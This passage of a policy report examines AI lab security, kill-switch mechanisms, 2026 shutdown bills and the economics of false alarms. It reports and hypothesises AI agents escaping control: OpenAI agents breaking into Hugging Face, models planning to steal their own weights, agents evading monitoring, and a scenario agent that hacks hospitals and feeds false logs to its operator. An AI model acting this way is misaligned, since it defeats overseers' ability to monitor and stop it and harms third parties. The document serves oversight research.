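The latest figures are not much higher. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the Financial Times reported in December 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that both companies were at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully" at that level. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

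The objection is reasonable, but Anthropic's own account is not very different. Faisal writes that in an August risk report, the company classed both sophisticated insiders and state attackers with previously unknown methods as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no leading developer meets the higher standard. The exclusion of sophisticated insiders matters more to the question of rebellion than that of foreign states, because a capable AI system working inside the company resembles an insider.

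Ordinary lapses also still happen. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article that puts the leading companies at roughly level 3, describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026. Unauthorised users reached the company's Mythos Preview model through an outside contractor's access on the day the company began a limited release. They seem to have used the model without taking its weights, but nobody would accept a breach like this at a weapons store.

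To improve their security, AI companies have begun to recruit from the American intelligence agencies, according to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026). But they have no equivalent of the NRC's inspectors, at least in the United States. Anthropic describes its safety policy as "a voluntary framework". The federal guidance on securing AI data centres was still a first public draft in August 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). An American policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would copy the nuclear model, with official hazard categories for AI models and independent examiners working inside the companies. It argues that this is needed because companies now decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough.

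### What the highest level would cost

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by Nevo, a co-author of RAND's study, estimates that full-scale data centres at level 5 would need "tens of billions" of dollars. It proposes that the government own them and run them in partnership with industry, as it does with the national laboratories. The draft standard for level 5 assumes an attacker with a budget of up to $1 billion, so the defence would cost at least ten times as much as the attack.

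Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Their first draft concentrates on measures such as buildings and special chips because these take years to prepare. A company that waits for a frightening result before it starts would have to rely for years on whatever containment it already had.

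The everyday loss of speed is harder to estimate, but the sources agree on what would cause it. Under the draft rules, staff would have to test and approve all code before it could run near the weights. Large transfers between sites would have to be made on encrypted disks, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several data centres. Thiergart said that separating information as strictly as secret American programmes usually do would reduce productivity too much to be workable. Thiergart also said that government clearances take too long for the industry and that leading engineers do not want to move to a data centre in the desert. RAND's experts disagreed about whether only a few dozen people, at most, should have any access to the weights.

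A sealed site is much more practical if it only has to run a finished model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that companies or governments could build such sites to level 5 now, with proven technology. The design uses one-way data links, keeps the software fixed, and admits few people. RAND accepts that these limits make the sites unsuitable for most purposes and recommends them for national security, emergency services and trials. Such a site is close to the air-gapped oracle, for which the containment argument was already strongest. The design does not help with running a chatbot for a billion people or training the next model.

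According to the draft standard, companies might accept isolation for more of their work if AI systems come to do most AI research. A leading model could then be worth more inside the company than on sale to customers, and cutting it off from the internet would sacrifice less income. Such a sealed laboratory would be easier to guard than today's products, but it would also hold the most capable systems, doing work that few people could check.

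An AI company has little reason to spend heavily on security before its competitors do. Nevo points out that a company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or corrupts its model, and that heavy security spending puts it at a disadvantage if its competitors don't follow. Nuclear operators also face commercial pressure, but the NRC holds them all to the same rules, so a plant that skimps on guards can't gain a lasting advantage from the savings.

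## Who could switch an AI off, and whether they would

AI companies guard their models less strictly than nuclear plants guard their fuel, so more depends on the kill switch. A switch is useful only if somebody controls the right equipment, has the authority to use it and is willing to accept the consequences. With a commercial AI system, the control, authority and willingness may belong to different people at different companies.

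### Where a stop can happen

Refineries and chemical plants have emergency systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes possible equivalents for AI at many levels, from the chips and buildings that run a system to the software and network connections that let it act. Each level has an "intervention owner", the person or organisation with technical control of the switch, who may not be the model's developer.

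The owner can choose between a narrow stop and a broad one at every level. The network and hardware examples below come from CSET, and the other two rows apply the same distinction.

| Level | Who usually controls it | Narrow stop | Broad stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The company that serves the model | Suspend one account | Cut off every user |
| The program that executes an agent's commands | Whoever runs the agent | Remove one tool | Block the program altogether |
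| Network | Internet providers and data centre operators | Block one address for a while | Disconnect many addresses |
| Hardware | The data centre's operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the whole data centre |

A narrow stop does less collateral damage, but it works only if the owner knows exactly what to stop. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can block that person's access without affecting other users. The worst incidents are likely to need the broadest stops. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping it may require owners to coordinate several broad stops at once.

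Before ordering a stop, officials would need to know where the incident is coming from, which stop would end it with the least disruption, who controls that stop and how to contact them, and how to check that it worked. OpenAI could not have answered even the first of these questions for nine days after its agents began breaking into Hugging Face.

### A ladder of six steps

In a white paper from Brown University, Colgan and colleagues examine whether American officials could cut an AI system's power. They order the possible responses so that each is a fallback for the ones before it. "Deployer" here means the company that puts a model to use; that company may have licensed the model from its developer.

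| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect the system and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer does not control |
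| 4. Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centre landlords | Officials must reach many private firms, and one missed connection is enough |
| 6. Cut the site off from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

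Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive response. Colgan and colleagues see signs that the first two steps are already in doubt, because agents in tests may be able to get around monitoring, and agents have acquired credentials their operators did not know about.

They give four reasons why officials might have to resort to the grid. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or it may be unable to. The system may have turned the company's credentials and monitoring against it. Or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. All four are very unlikely to happen together by chance, but a capable system could bring them about by deceiving or persuading the people in charge, which makes it a possible common cause of failure for the whole ladder of shutdown measures.

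### An agent on leased servers

Colgan and colleagues imagine a moderately capable system on identifiable hardware, rather than a threat to civilisation that might lead officials to quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

In one example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations, and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a shared data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the model's developer no control over the finished agent or the servers, so the developer cannot shut the agent down.

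Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It also creates new credentials for itself. Nobody has a complete list of them, so cancelling the known ones does not cut it off. The agent starts extracting payments that it presents as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the people defending the victims. Throughout, it feeds the firm false logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

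The firm could stop its agent, but someone would first have to convince the firm that its records are false. Otherwise the decision falls to the operator of the data centre, who would have a complaint from outsiders about a paying customer whose records look normal. An operator who shuts down the wrong customer can expect to be sued, so the cautious choice would be to wait for a court order, which would leave the agent running in the meantime.

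The example requires only one firm and some rented servers. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could host such an agent are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than the data centres where companies train models.

### Backup power, legal authority and speed

Data centres have batteries and generators because their customers pay for uninterrupted service. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Many data centres do this. In July 2024, after a transmission line fault, about 60 data centres in northern Virginia switched to their own power at almost the same time.

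Cutting a site's grid connection is useful mainly when the operator refuses to cooperate or can't be reached. An operator who cooperates can turn off the backup generators too, but otherwise they would keep running, and officials would have to wait for the fuel to run out or send people into the building.

When private firms will not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts, with cutting power through the grid as "at best a weak backstop". A court order could overcome an operator's refusal, but it would take time. Colgan and colleagues describe the powers that officials might use to force a network disconnection as ill-suited, untested or both. Emergency powers over electricity are mostly meant to keep power flowing. The best known, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, lets the Energy Secretary order companies to do so during a shortage.

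Colgan and colleagues add a caveat to their whole analysis. Some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device, and pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

How fast a model could be copied out of a data centre depends on its containment. The two-terabyte model would take about 230 days to copy out through a hardware cap, but less than half an hour over an unrestricted connection of ten gigabits a second, which is ordinary in a data centre. The copy would still need suitable hardware at the other end. Half an hour would give a court little time to act. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop a single agent in September, even though it was acting on its own machines and didn't need a court order.

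### Bills and orders in 2026

American politicians began proposing compulsory kill switches soon after the Hugging Face break-in. The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely.

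The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide when to order a stop, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. An order could follow any of these events:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended behaviour by the system kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage;
- the system conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
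- the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

The list usefully lets officials act without waiting for deaths if a system has interfered with its switch. The last item is very broad, though. Chatbots often do things nobody intended, and a Secretary could read the clause as covering much ordinary misbehaviour or almost none. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

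A company could appeal within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day in fines. A model that earns $10 billion a year brings in about $27 million a day, so a company could in principle pay the fine out of revenue. The government could also take the company to court.

The bill has gaps where the incidents of 2026 occurred. It covers systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The bill would also give companies 15 days to report an incident, although that attack lasted only about two days.

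The bill would probably not cover the firm in the Brown scenario either. It applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, which a mid-sized firm is unlikely to have done. The bill would probably cover the model's developer, but in that scenario the developer has no way to switch the model off. Homeland Security could change the definitions by rule every year, so it could close some of these gaps without a new law.

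Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would instead make companies build an off switch for superintelligent models and, according to Stan, leave the switch with them. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul did so (Touchberry (2026), *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). According to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, Paul objected that Congress might kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology. The day before, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had found no timetable for a vote on any of the Senate's AI bills. CSET also lists Senate bill 5417, which is probably Kennedy's bill under its official number, among the proposals for a compulsory switch.

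McEachran (2026) reports in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that the Republican Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill on September 24 with the same name as Kennedy's. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of September 18 directs state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. It does not yet oblige companies to install anything. Five days later, Newsom named four experts to advise on the recommendations the order requires. One proposal under consideration would place independent inspectors inside the companies, according to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026).

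| Proposal | Who would decide | What would trigger a stop | Tests of the switch | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieu and Moran | Secretary of Homeland Security | Any of the four events above, outside testing | Audit after an order, no drill beforehand | In a House committee in late November |
| Kennedy | The company | The company's own judgement | None reported | Blocked in the Senate on September 16 |
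| Kean | Presumably the company | Presumably its own judgement | None reported | Introduced on September 24 |
| Newsom | Not settled | A "rogue" model, not yet defined | Regular checks | Advisers named on September 23 |

Lieu wants Congress to pass the House bill before its term ends in January, when unfinished bills lapse. He has more influence than he had in July, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on November 18. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, comes from the argument that a national switch does nothing about systems built in the United States.

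Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. This is slightly unfair to the House bill, which requires a working shutdown mechanism and an audit after each use. But the mechanism belongs to the company that serves the model, so it sits on the middle steps of the ladder. None of these proposals gives a data centre's operator or a utility clear instructions for what to do if the company's own switch fails.

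### What makes a system hard to unplug

Officials at the British Foreign Office asked the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. His answer, in *Can't we just unplug it?* (2023), identifies six properties that make any system hard to stop. It leaves aside whether the AI would want to resist.

Sourbut argues that enough of any one of several properties can make an AI system very hard to unplug. The simplest is speed, because people who have the switch may still react too late. A system may also be hard to perceive as dangerous until its influence is already large. It may be robust, with no single part whose loss would stop it. Engineers work hard to make systems robust, and they explicitly plan for someone cutting the power to some of their machines. Other things people value may come to depend on the system. It may have defences, such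 as weapons, hacking skills, propaganda or legal protection. And it may expand by copying itself or acquiring resources, which tends to produce several of the other properties.

Companies have commercial reasons to make their systems fast and robust and to attract many customers who depend on them, so these traits can arise without a rogue AI. Sourbut thinks defences, expansion and concealment are more likely to come later, from systems that understand their own situation.

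Of the six, Sourbut expected dependence to matter soonest. When a service becomes essential, shutting it down harms people who have done nothing wrong, which gives them a reason to oppose the shutdown. The answer to "can we unplug it?" then depends on who "we" includes. He also expected attachment to produce as much resistance as money, because some users would treat AI systems as friends or partners.

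OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, a model many users had grown fond of. Users protested, some as if they had lost a friend, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days. The shutdown was reversed without the model having to do anything. Nobody had claimed that GPT-4o was about to rebel, however, so this does not show that users would have defended a dangerous system.

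### Whether companies explain the warnings away

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that companies would use the switch. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they observe that today's AI runs in corporate data centres and that it is hard to get companies to shut down systems that earn them money. They write that companies have already seen models plan to steal their own weights and dismissed each case because either the model was too incompetent to succeed or the test was too contrived to count.

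Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if this continues, the only thing preventing an escape is that models are not yet capable enough. They add that a system cleverer than people would hide its plans until it could get away, so its operators would never get the warning that was supposed to make them act.

Some of the dismissals were correct. Google DeepMind showed that unclear instructions explained much of the apparent resistance in the early shutdown tests, and a company that halted its business over every such result would soon stop testing. But a company will carry on whether its explanation is good or merely convenient. OpenAI's on-call staff had an explanation for the alert in June 2026, and the activity did come from a test. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies "have no prayer" without the right policies and need to settle their response in advance.

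Companies do sometimes give up revenue or progress, though. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models twice in 2026. In April 2025 it began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o three days after releasing it, because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI gave up little in that case, since it could restore the previous version and customers lost very little.

A more expensive shutdown involved driverless cars. On October 2, 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and within two days the company had halted its driverless cars across the country. Cruise never recovered its position, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business the following year. Both sides of the argument can use this case,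 because the company did stop its cars at great expense, but only after a regulator had acted. Cruise also later admitted to having given federal investigators a false account of the crash.

Past cases suggest that companies stop an AI product after visible harm, especially when a regulator is watching or an older version is available. No company on record has shut down a very profitable AI product because of a warning alone. The first company to stop also bears the cost while its rivals keep selling.

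### The price of a false alarm

Operators can also hesitate for the good reason that the alarm may be false. Suppose a stop costs C whether or not the danger is real, and prevents harm H if it is. If p is the probability that the alarm is genuine, stopping is worthwhile on average when p × H is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/H. Here are three stops, with illustrative figures, that would each prevent $1 billion of harm.

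| Stop | Cost | How likely the danger must be |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one test run | $100,000 | 0.01% |
| Suspend one product for a day | $30 million | 3% |
| Cut off a model that hospitals and payment systems rely on | $600 million | 60% |

Most alarms will have well under a 60% chance of being genuine. A company might run a million agents a month, ten of them dangerous, with a very good monitor that catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags only one harmless agent in a thousand. The monitor would raise about ten genuine alarms and a thousand false ones, so each alarm would have about a 1% chance of being genuine. That is ample reason to pause a test run, but not to suspend a product, let alone interrupt a hospital. People in charge of a model that hospitals or payments depend on will wait for better evidence while any damage continues, and on these figures they would be right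 to wait.

The threshold rises further if the switch may not work. If cutting off the hospital's model has only a 50% chance of preventing the harm, C is still $600 million but the expected benefit is at most $500 million, so pressing the switch would not be justified even if the danger were certain. Vermeer reaches a similar conclusion about the most drastic measures against an AI that has spread around the world. These measures would severely disrupt essential services and are unlikely to be fully effective, because the internet is widely distributed and has many spare routes.

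An outage in July 2024 gives some idea of what an accidental shutdown on this scale would be like. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

A compulsory switch could also become a target. If every data centre used Nitzberg's chips, an attacker who blocked the permission signal, or an ordinary fault, could switch off a country's AI services. False alarms would be more likely and would affect far more systems. The opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) argues what its title says, which exaggerates a real danger.

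The better remedy is to lower C by making a shutdown less disruptive. The House bill would require Homeland Security to consider measures that move essential work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, and to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. McEachran advises organisations that use AI to plan for a shutdown. If a hospital can return to last year's model in ten minutes, its supplier can reasonably switch off the current one in response to a much weaker warning.

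### Stops that nobody has to order

Some stops do little enough harm that they can be automatic. American stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close. This happened four times in March 2020. No official had to judge whether the panic was justified or find the courage to act, and traders knew the rule in advance.

On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital began sending millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Before the market opened, the firm's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but the emails were not designed as alarms and nobody acted on them.

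A badly chosen automatic rule can be worse than none. In January 2016 China introduced an automatic trading halt with tight limits. Investors rushed to sell before a halt could stop them, the market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the rule that week. A company will probably also turn off a monitor that stops valuable work every few days for no good reason.

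For AI agents, this favours automating narrow shutdowns and leaving broad ones to people. Pausing a single run disrupts little, so a machine can do it on weak evidence and people can investigate afterwards. OpenAI is moving in this direction and told Axios that its goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automation is attractive because agents can do a great deal in the time it takes to wake a manager.

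But an automatic stop can also fail, as OpenAI's did in September and the breakers at the Salem reactor did in 1983. Newsom's requirement for regular checks is therefore valuable, and it is the main thing missing from the House bill. If the switch was never connected to half the servers, an audit after an emergency order would find this too late.

A proper shutdown rehearsal would switch something off. Netflix has done this for years with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down its servers at random during working hours so that engineers have to build a service that survives the loss. AI companies could adapt the idea by withdrawing a model from a few willing customers without notice, timing how long the stop takes, and checking whether the customers' backups work. They would have to be careful not to make the model itself resilient to shutdown, as Netflix does with its service. The goal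 should be for the model to stop while customers, such as hospitals, keep running.
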